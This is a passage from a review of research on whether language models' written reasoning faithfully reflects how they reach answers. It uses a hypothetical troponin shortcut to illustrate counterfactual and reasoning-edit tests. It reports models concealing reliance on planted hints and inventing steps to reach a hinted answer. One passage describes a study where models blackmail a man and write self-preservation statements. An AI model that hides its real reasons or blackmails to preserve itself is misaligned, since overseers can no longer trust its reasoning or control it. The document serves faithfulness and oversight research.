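Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tried to identify a model's method from its answers in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty tasks in which points on a plane belonged to different groups, arranged in patterns such as rings, spirals or a chequerboard. The prompt contained 60 labelled points, and Claude had to label a grid of 400 others. They compared its labels with those from 252 versions of standard statistical methods. The closest was a Gaussian process, a method that gives nearby examples more weight than distant ones, which matched Claude's labels on 91.6% of the grid. Copying the label of the nearest example matched 91.0%.

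These figures are weaker evidence about mechanism than they look, because two methods that both label most points correctly will agree on most points however they work. A model that had inferred the exact rule for a ring would also agree closely with a Gaussian process. The close agreement also disappeared on datasets with more columns, where the best match was only 64.8%. The troponin prompt gives five details about each patient, which is more than the two coordinates of a point in the plane but fewer than the number of columns in most of those datasets, so it is unclear which result applies.

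In a separate experiment on the same twenty tasks, Claude saw 160 labelled points. In a single response, it had to predict the labels of 40 more, explain its rule in words and write the rule as a formula. Garnelo and Czarnecki drew the boundary the formula implied, then judged whether the rule and the predictions matched the data. Both matched in 6 tasks, only the predictions matched in 4, and neither matched in 10.

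The stated rule therefore missed the data in 14 of the 20 tasks, but this is not a count of unfaithful explanations. Like GPT-4's rules about coloured shapes, a rule can be wrong about the data and still describe the model's own predictions. Write *p* for the share of points the model predicts correctly and *r* for the share its stated rule gets right. If there are two groups, the share of points on which the rule and the predictions agree must lie between

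|*p* + *r* − 1| and 1 − |*p* − *r*|.

The table applies this to the three outcomes, with invented values of *p* and *r*:

| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tasks | *p* and *r* (illustrative) | Possible agreement between rule and predictions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 95%, 95% | 90–100% |
| Yes | No | 4 | 95%, 60% | 55–65% |
| No | No | 10 | 60%, 60% | 20–100% |

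Only the four tasks in the middle row show a clear mismatch between what Claude stated and what it did. In the ten tasks where the stated rule and the predictions were both wrong, the rule might describe Claude's predictions perfectly or hardly at all. Running the rule's formula on the 40 points and comparing the results with Claude's predictions would show how well they match, but Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the rule and the predictions only with the data.

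The troponin shortcut gives the same wrong answer about the kidney patient as the model does, so someone looking for overgeneralised rules should not discard a stated rule just because it doesn't fit the data.

In all these experiments, the model was prompted to state its rule. Reasoning written before the answer has more opportunity to affect it, so the gap may be smaller there.

### Two critiques of written reasoning

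*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* argues that this opportunity is not enough. The paper sets four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation: changing a step can change the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the reasoning, the text discloses all the critical causes, and the steps are sound. The last condition does not suit a search for faulty rules. A trace that accurately records the troponin shortcut is useful because it shows the unsound step. The paper concedes that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly.

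A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, but an analysis of the network showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4. The paper also describes a model that miscalculated one side of a triangle as 16 and then used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. According to the paper, such mismatches occur because a network carries out many computations in parallel, while the text can follow only one line of steps.

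A stated rule can fit a model's answers without being the method that produced them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 36 + 59 partly by lookup but described its method as carrying. Carrying fits the model's correct answers, but it would probably be a bad guide to its mistakes, which need not look like those of a pupil who forgets to carry.

The paper also estimates how often researchers overlook this problem. Of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning, 217 based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects what the model computes. Among medical AI papers, 14 of 35 did. A language model classified the papers from excerpts, with extra manual checks for the medical papers.

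Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found that models sometimes applied their written reasoning inconsistently, even with no hints planted in the prompts. They used 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

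Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it wrote that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. If the hemisphere rule had been driving both answers, the second would have been yes.

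Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no. The rate of inconsistent pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o mini. Some of these contradictions may arise only because changing the wording can change which facts a model recalls. But in a median of 18% of the inconsistent pairs, the model cited the same facts and changed only the argument.

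The troponin prompt's writer could use this check by asking whether the kidney patient is having a heart attack and, in a separate run, whether the patient's condition is something other than a heart attack. Contradictory answers would show that the stated rule is not determining the model's answers. Consistent answers would be less informative, since Arcuschin and colleagues regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

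### Why imperfect reasoning can still be informative

According to several replies, these critiques set the wrong standard. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks whether the text contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, even if it leaves some things out. It suggests thinking of the text as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* accepts that on hard problems the written steps can be part of the computation.

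This reply is less convincing for the troponin shortcut than for a long calculation. Comparing one number with a limit is easy enough for a model to do without writing anything, so the sentence about troponin may have no effect on the prediction. The written steps are more likely to matter for a patient with several blood samples, an unclear ECG and conflicting symptoms.

Another reply, made in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), is that a model can fail to mention a hint without being unfaithful, because no step-by-step text could report everything a network computes. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that one of the most cited early studies tested the very simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The study gave good grounds to reject that view, but it did not rule out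 that the written reasoning is one of several influences on the answer.

An explanation can also be useful for only some purposes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* considers a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge. The justification helps a doctor check that diagnosis but doesn't help predict which patients the model will misdiagnose.

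Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. That makes it useful for finding overgeneralised rules. A reader who finds the shortcut in the text can predict a specific error on the kidney patient and test for it, and Mayne and colleagues found that explanations make such predictions more accurate. Finding only the cardiologists' definition gives the reader little reassurance, because a model can recite the definition and still base its answer on how closely a patient resembles those in the prompt.

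## Testing the rule by changing the patient's details

A reader who suspects the model of using the troponin shortcut can test this without relying on the model's explanations, by changing some of a patient's details, running the model again and comparing the answers. The altered case is called a counterfactual. The most useful counterfactuals are discriminating cases, where the candidate rules lead to different answers.

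### Building a discriminating case

The first step is to list each rule's conditions. The shortcut requires only a troponin above 20 ng/L, while the guideline rule also requires a changing level and evidence of ischaemia. The rules therefore give different results mainly for patients who have a high troponin but fail at least one of the guideline's other conditions, so an edit has to produce such a patient.

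Many plausible edits to a patient's details do not make the two rules give different answers. If a tester deletes patient A's ECG changes, both rules still give "heart attack", because the patient's chest pain can count as evidence of ischaemia. Changing the second troponin value from 240 to 62 makes the rules give different answers, but the right answer is then debatable, since someone who arrives late can have a heart attack with a flat troponin. The right answer is much less debatable for the kidney patient, who has no symptoms and an unchanged ECG.

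*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how one edit can reveal what a model is relying on. Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. An automated investigator then renamed the inputs "a" and "b", and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Renaming the inputs doesn't change what the function does, so Gemma must have been relying on the names.

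### A two-by-two test

A stronger test of the troponin shortcut varies two things. The patient either has acute symptoms with new ischaemic ECG changes, or has stable kidney disease with no symptoms and an unchanged ECG. Troponin is either normal or elevated. In the elevated cases it rises from 80 to 240 in the acute patient and stays at about 80 in the stable one. The results might look like this:

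| Patient (illustrative) | "Heart attack" answers, normal troponin | "Heart attack" answers, elevated troponin | Effect of troponin | Effect under the guideline rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Acute symptoms | 7% | 97% | 90 points | Large |
| Stable kidney disease | 2% | 90% | 88 points | Almost none |

The 88-point effect in the stable patient supports the shortcut, because the guideline rule predicts almost no effect there.

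Testing the acute patient as well can reveal a different fault, a model that answers "no heart attack" for everyone. Changing the stable patient's troponin would not change that model's answer, so a tester who looked only at the stable patient would wrongly conclude that the model followed the guideline.

With 50 runs in each cell, the margin of error on the 88-point difference is about ±9 points. With ten runs, it is about ±20. More runs do not make the result apply to more patients, because all 50 use the same patient age, wording and layout. A general claim about kidney patients would require testing several different ones.

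It also helps to decide in advance what counts as an effect. Karvonen and colleagues treated an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They did not use the results in between.

### Rival rules that predict the same change

An 88-point effect rules out the guideline rule, but other faulty rules predict it too. The model might require a troponin of three times the limit. It might copy the closest patient in the prompt, which gives "heart attack" above 26.5. Running the stable kidney patient at several steady troponin levels separates these possibilities:

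| Steady troponin, ng/L (illustrative) | Any elevation | Closest patient | Three times the limit | Guideline |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No heart attack | No heart attack | No heart attack | No heart attack |
| 24 | Heart attack | No heart attack | No heart attack | No heart attack |
| 40 | Heart attack | Heart attack | No heart attack | No heart attack |
| 80 | Heart attack | Heart attack | Heart attack | No heart attack |

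A test that compares only 8 with 80 cannot distinguish the three faulty rules. If the record shows a warning flag beside high results, the model may also be reacting to the flag, so the tester should run the 80 case again without it.

A result that suggests the model has not overgeneralised also needs checking. If troponin had no effect on the answer for the stable patient, the model might be following the guideline, or it might be exempting everyone with kidney disease. To find out which, the tester can change the kidney patient's details to include chest pain, new ischaemic ECG changes and a troponin that rises from 80 to 240. If the model is following the guideline, its answer should change to "heart attack".

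### Narrow or broad?

Testing another marker is necessary to distinguish the narrow shortcut from the broad one. The scope test starts with the stable patient at a normal troponin and raises C-reactive protein. Troponin starts at a normal level because, if the model already answered "heart attack" 90% of the time, raising C-reactive protein could increase that rate by at most 10 percentage points.

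| Edit to the stable patient (illustrative) | Question | Narrow shortcut | Broad shortcut | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin raised | Heart attack? | Yes | Yes | No |
| C-reactive protein raised | Heart attack? | No | Yes | No |
| C-reactive protein raised, no cough, clear chest X-ray | Pneumonia? | No prediction | Yes | No |

If the model answers "no" to the second question but "yes" to the third, neither shortcut explains its answers well. The model may instead be treating each marker as proof of a disease it associates with that marker. This rule is broader than the troponin shortcut, but it would not lead the model to diagnose a heart attack from C-reactive protein. Testing a few more markers would show how widely the model applies the rule.

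C-reactive protein can also rise after a heart attack, so a small increase in "heart attack" answers would not be clear evidence of the broad rule, but an increase as large as the one for troponin would be.

### Paraphrases, irrelevant edits and impossible patients

Any change to a prompt can shift a model's answers a little, so the tester needs to measure how much they vary when nothing relevant has changed. The tester can reword the same case several times. Alternatively, the tester can change a detail that should not matter, such as the day of the week, and run the model as many times as for the troponin edit.

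Rewording the prompt is most likely to matter near the point where the model's answer switches. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on predicting from age and education whether people earned more than $50,000. Across 50 versions of the prompt, the predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. A kidney patient with a troponin of 80 should therefore give steadier results than one with a troponin of 21.

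Edits can also produce patients who could not exist. Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied an automatic editing method to records of breast cancer patients. The method changed one woman's age from 60–69 to 30–39 but left the statement that she had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Similarly, if the tester in the troponin test changes "chronic kidney disease" to "normal kidneys" but leaves a note about dialysis, the model may be responding to the contradiction.

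The remedy is to change linked details together, but then the tester can't tell which of them had the effect. To avoid this problem, Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to filter out edits that changed several things at once. They also filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a small change in wording. In medicine, a tester often can't avoid changing several details, and the best they can do is run the linked edits in different combinations.

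### Adding a counterexample to the prompt

Another test adds a seventh solved case, a kidney patient with a steady troponin of 80, labelled "no heart attack". The tester then checks both the rule the model states and its answers about other patients. In the earlier two-rule calculation, one such case was enough to make the shortcut unlikely.

The other patients should not resemble the new example too closely. A model that copies the closest patient would change its answers only near 80, so steady levels of 40 and 120 are better choices. The tester should also include some real heart attacks, because the extra "no heart attack" label may make the model more reluctant to diagnose any heart attack, much as examples made a model less likely to report drug use in general. As a control, the tester can replace the kidney patient with one who has a normal troponin and the same label. That patient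 fits both rules, so any effect must come from something other than evidence against one of them.

| | Answers about other stable patients change | Answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule changes | The stated rule may be guiding the answers | The model states the correction but does not apply it |
| Stated rule stays the same | The stated rule does not account for the answers | The model has not learned from the counterexample, perhaps because the shortcut comes from pretraining |

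The top left result is the best one, but it doesn't prove that the written rule influences the answer. The model reads the new example both when it writes the rule and when it answers, so the example could change both without one influencing the other.

Training studies confirm that explanations and behaviour can change separately. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for making them agree. Explanations became better at predicting the model's behaviour when they were trained, and training the behaviour made the model safer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers. They planted cues in some prompts, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". They point out that a model trained this way may defer to the professor as much as before and only admit it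 more often. A hospital that only asked the model to state its rule could mistake this kind of change for a correction of the rule.

### Measuring the effect of every detail

The two-by-two test requires a suspect. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, instead measured the effect of every detail in a question and compared it with how often the model's explanations cited that detail. For one edit, the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers shift:

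effect = Σ P(answer after the edit) × ln[P(answer after the edit) / P(answer before the edit)].

The sum runs over the possible answers. If a detail has several alternative values, the effect is the average over all of them. An edit that changes nothing scores 0. Lowering the stable kidney patient's troponin to normal, which cuts "heart attack" answers from 90% to 2%, would score

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) ≈ 2.16.

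The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much each detail affects the model's answers and how often its explanations mention that detail. A model scores well if it mentions influential details often and unimportant ones rarely.

Matton and colleagues tested three older models on 30 medical exam questions about patients, collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. They deleted details instead of altering them, because it is hard to judge how much a small change in a clinical value matters. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty was large, with a 90% interval of 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude.

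One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old cheerleader who had collapsed, denied being underweight and refused food. Of the details reported for Claude, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect, 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, whose effects were only 0.07 and 0.10.

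This method is good at finding influences that a model leaves out of its explanation, but it would be a poor test for the troponin shortcut. Troponin affects the answer under both the shortcut and the guideline rule, so an accurate explanation mentions it in either case. A model could therefore get a perfect score while using the shortcut. The rules differ in how the effect of troponin depends on the patient's other details, and editing one detail at a time can miss this.

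Linked details cause problems here too. This method produced the impossible breast cancer patient. If a tester deletes a kidney disease diagnosis but leaves in a raised creatinine that points to it, the effect of kidney disease will look smaller than it is.

### Predicting answers from an explanation

Changing a patient's details can also test whether an explanation is informative. An informative explanation should help a reader predict the model's answers to related cases, a property known as simulatability. For example, a reader who knows only that the model correctly diagnosed patient A might expect it to get the kidney patient right too, but would expect it to get the kidney patient wrong after also reading "elevated troponin indicates a heart attack" in its explanation.

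Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind among the studies discussed here. They used 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The others covered income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

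Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models, the predictors, then guessed its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. Except in the moral dilemmas, the similar case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two details. Using real records largely avoids describing patients who could not exist.

The main measure is normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

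NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

NSG is the share of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy that the explanations achieve. If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, that is 9 of the 30 points available, so NSG is 30%. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Average NSG across models was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

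Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. Qwen3-32B's NSG was 35.6%, but a predictor that always gave Qwen's most common answer to each question would have reached 77.8%. Giving Qwen the role of a general assistant, a physician or a cardiologist in the heart disease prompt made no significant difference, and neither did similar changes on two other datasets.

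Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, NSG was higher with the models' own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

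This is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. In a summary of the work, the researchers suggest that a model may be able to observe its own reasoning, or may have learned facts about itself in training. But the substitutes produced 88–95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply by justifying the same answer.

Some of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected a different one in 17–39% of cases without an explanation and in 12–20% with one. The explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points for the two strongest predictors and by 11 or 12 points for the other three.

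In 5.8–15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though some predictors might have been wrong without them too. Because NSG is an average, a good score does not rule out a serious error about one type of patient.

For the Qwen models, the short explanations given to users predicted behaviour better than the full reasoning, which was more than five times as long. Perhaps the important details were harder to find in the full reasoning, or perhaps being asked for an explanation made the model pick them out.

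### When the predictor already knows the answer

A predictor can do well by solving the problem itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was right half the time, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% with only a description of the task, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

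Hiding the category names caused another problem. The best "explanation" was then one that only revealed which name belonged to which category and said nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control and testing more of the cases the classifier gets wrong.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring how much more accurate predictions are with an explanation than without one. In the troponin example, a predictor with knowledge of cardiology will match a shortcut model's answers on patients A to F by giving the guideline answer, whatever the explanation contains. Stable patients with a high troponin are the useful cases, because the predictor can be right only by predicting that the model will give the wrong answer.

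In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behaviour. They took yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and altered them in several ways, for example by replacing "all" with "some". Explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The gain also depended on how they altered the question, so a tester who tries many edits and reports only the most favourable ones could make almost any explanation look useful.

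The positive results are fairly new. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, tested four kinds of explanation for two small models and found that, on average, none worked better than no explanation. The models were much weaker than 2026 models, but the test was harder in one way, because its new questions included phrases that had not appeared in the explained examples.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

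A tester could instead ask the model which different patient details would have changed its answer. For the kidney patient, it might reply, "If troponin had been 15, I would have answered 'no heart attack'." A reply like this is called a self-generated counterfactual, and the tester can check whether it is true by running the model on the edited case.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models in this way. Their heart disease task had 1,936 imaginary patients, covering every combination of 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels. Each model first diagnosed all of them, which showed every point where its answer switched. It then had to edit each patient's details so that its diagnosis would change. One version of the task allowed any edit, and the other required the smallest edit that would work.

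| Heart disease task | Free edits that changed the answer | Average overshoot of successful free edits | "Smallest" edits that changed the answer | Edits that were in fact the smallest possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.47 | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.34 | 19% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94% | 0.41 | 34% | 19% |
| o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 18% |

The last column is for the version that asked for the smallest edit. Overshoot is how much further the model moved the patient than it needed to, averaged over the four details. On this scale, 1 is the distance between the two most different patients, and changing only cholesterol, from its lowest value to its highest, moves a patient by 0.25. OpenAI's o3 therefore overshot by as much as two such changes. In about a third of its free edits, it chose the most extreme patient available.

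Across all seven models, 91–100% of the free edits worked, but only 19–34% of the supposedly smallest ones did. An edit that makes everything about the patient healthy is almost certain to change the diagnosis, so it reveals little about the rule. An edit that stops short of the boundary is worse because it misrepresents how the model behaves. For the kidney patient, lowering troponin to 5 would change the diagnosis under all three faulty rules in the earlier table, while lowering it to 75 would not change the diagnosis if the model uses the simple shortcut.

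In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials, so an inability to measure distances does not explain the models' failures. DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer in 30 samples of its reasoning on a house-price task, and it often wrote as if the boundary belonged to some other system. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate on the smallest edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

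Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit short texts so that the models' own answers would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits were usually close to the original text, but the researchers could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked, because the number of possible texts is practically unlimited.

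They also tried asking the model to identify its reasons before it edited the text. The edits then matched people's reasons better, but changed the model's answer less often. If the same happened with patients, asking for reasons first would give edits that look better to a doctor but describe the model less accurately.

### Why the results differ

The 2026 study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues is encouraging about explanations and the 2025 study by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues is not, but they measured different abilities. In the 2026 study, someone else chose the second case, and the predictor only had to choose between two answers. In the 2025 study, the model had to find a case itself and know exactly where its answer would switch.

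A vague explanation can be enough to predict how a model's answer will change. For example, "I relied on the high troponin" suggests that the answer will change if troponin drops from 80 to 8. But it does not specify the threshold, which could be 60, 26.5 or 20, and the model would need that threshold to find the smallest edit that changes its answer. The same model can therefore give a useful explanation and a wrong self-generated counterfactual for the same patient.

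The two studies also measured success differently. Mayne, Kang and colleagues counted any improvement over predictions made without an explanation, and the predictors' average accuracy with explanations was still only between 70% and 82%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues required each edit to succeed and measured its distance from the best possible one. They also tested older models, which may explain some of the difference in results, though o3 did little better than much weaker models on the heart disease task.

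Models may be poor at predicting which edits to a prompt would change their behaviour because ordinary training never rewards them for it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to do this on thousands of edits, and accuracy improved even on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. The gains were more uneven for Hase and Potts, whose training raised a score for detecting the influence of planted cues by 35 points but improved predictions about more general edits by only 2. Detecting the troponin shortcut is probably more like predicting the effects of general edits, because nobody planted the shortcut.

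Anyone who can run the model can test its stated rule directly instead of relying on the model's description of its own behaviour. They can use the rule to choose which of the patient's details to change. For example, running the kidney patient's case at 8, 24, 40 and 80 ng/L shows where the model's answer switches.

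## Testing the rule by editing the written reasoning

To test whether the sentence "elevated troponin indicates a heart attack" in a model's reasoning helped to produce its answer, a tester can edit the sentence, leave the patient's details alone and let the model continue from the edited text. Changing the patient's troponin level would only show whether the answer depends on troponin. Editing the sentence doesn't show whether the rule fits the model's other answers or matches a computation in the network. The tester also needs the model's full reasoning, so the method doesn't work on products that show only a summary.

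### The basic edits

Most of these tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For the kidney patient, they might look like this:

- Cut the reasoning short. The tester keeps only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asks for an answer each time. If the answer is already "heart attack" before the sentence about troponin, the model did not need that sentence.
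- Delete a step. The tester removes only the troponin sentence and lets the model continue.
- Insert an error. The tester changes "troponin is 80" to "troponin is 8" and lets the model continue.
- Paraphrase. The tester rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning, to check that the answer doesn't depend on the exact wording.
- Use filler. The tester replaces the whole text with dots, to check whether extra length alone helps the model.

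Lanham and colleagues used all of these except deletion, which later studies added. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests and found that the written reasoning mattered much more on some tests than on others. It changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Paraphrasing the reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, and dots did not improve it.

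One of their examples shows why a changed answer can be hard to interpret. The correct answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model correctly calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The edit changed the answer, but not to the one that the edited reasoning implied. With only two possible answers, as in the troponin example, any disruption that changes the model's answer produces the same result as following the edit.

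### Replacing the rule

Suppose the model's reasoning about the kidney patient ends with "troponin is high, so infarction". The tester replaces this with "troponin is high but stable, so chronic injury", deletes anything after it, and lets the model continue from there 50 times.

This edit changes three things at once. It adds the fact that the level is stable, it applies a different rule, and it names a different diagnosis. A model that simply repeats the last diagnosis in its reasoning would change its answer too. Separate edits can help to tell these effects apart:

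| Text from which the model continues (illustrative) | "Heart attack" answers out of 50 |
|---|---:|
| Original: "troponin is high, so infarction" | 47 |
| Reworded: "the troponin level is raised, so infarction" | 46 |
| Sentence deleted | 42 |
| Full replacement: "troponin is high but stable, so chronic injury" | 4 |
| New fact only: "troponin is high but stable" | 38 |
| New rule only: "high troponin means infarction only if the level is changing" | 15 |

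The drop from 47 to 4 shows that editing the text can change the answer. The new rule alone has a large effect, even though it doesn't include this patient's diagnosis, so the model seems to be applying the rule to the two troponin values. To check this, the tester can make the same edit in patient A's reasoning. Patient A's troponin rose from 60 to 240, so the answer should stay "heart attack". If it changes, the model may only be reacting to the more cautious tone.

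In these invented results, the model still answers "heart attack" 42 times out of 50 without the original sentence, so that sentence made little difference. Replacing it with a different sentence could change the answer almost completely, but this doesn't prove that the original sentence caused the original answer.

Suppose instead that the model had still answered "heart attack" 46 times after the full replacement. It would not have needed the original sentence to reach its answer, but its network may still be using the shortcut, whatever the written reasoning says. Some studies would count this reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, for example, applies a version of the filler test in which an unchanged answer counts as unfaithful. By that standard, a model that accurately wrote down the rule its network was using would fail if its answer stayed the same.

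### When the model rejects the edit

A model can also give the same answer because it takes the edit into account and rejects it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. One kind of edit inserted a false general rule, for example that multiplying a two-digit number by 9 always gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of the number. One model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. The models usually recovered from all seven kinds of edit.

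The tester therefore has to read the continuation as well as the answer. *RFEval* (2026) treats a response as faithful if it follows the inserted faulty reasoning to a wrong answer or openly corrects that reasoning, and as unfaithful if it corrects the reasoning without saying so. In the troponin test, an open correction might even reveal another rule, such as "but four times the limit is too high for chronic injury".

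Paraphrasing is not a fully neutral control. It lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit von Recum and colleagues tried, probably because it removed expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in the models' ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 8% of those they wrote after a paraphrase. Lanham and colleagues had found no such problem, but their model typically wrote only about four sentences. With current reasoning models, a reworded control should keep phrases such as "wait" and "let me check".

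Handwritten edits can also understate how much the written reasoning affects what the model does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair. Handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had little effect on how often the models did it, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. For the kidney patient, the tester could let the model write the next sentence a few hundred times and pick one that calls the troponin level stable.

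A related problem with deletion is that the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly affected the decision to blackmail, although a reader would probably have taken self-preservation for the motive. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

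Part of a prompt can also influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint that favoured a wrong answer and collected reasoning that led to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the beginning of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they included, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. A tester could do the same with the troponin prompt by taking reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the six example patients and putting it into a prompt without examples. If the model then answers "heart attack" more often, the examples influence its answers at least partly through the written reasoning.

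### When a task needs the written steps

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models generally depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found that larger models depended more on their reasoning in a task that models can't do without writing it out.

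The task starts with four letters in four boxes and lists a series of swaps. After each swap, the model writes down which letter is in which box. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. The answer counted as following the edit only if it was what the remaining swaps would produce from the wrong arrangement. This avoids the problem in the algebra example, because only one of the 24 possible final arrangements counts.

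The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97–100% of the time. Small models often failed because they could not keep track of the swaps. But even when their own steps had been correct up to the edit, the smallest models followed it only 39–44% of the time. Without written steps, every model that could do the task at all did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps.

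The two results are compatible because a larger model can answer more questions without written steps but uses the steps more reliably when it needs them. The troponin shortcut, which needs no written steps, resembles the school science questions more than the box task.

Xin's models also rarely corrected the error, unlike those of von Recum and colleagues. One likely reason is that Xin's models wrote in a fixed format, with the Qwen models' longer reasoning mode switched off, which left little room for self-correction.

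### An audit of medical reasoning

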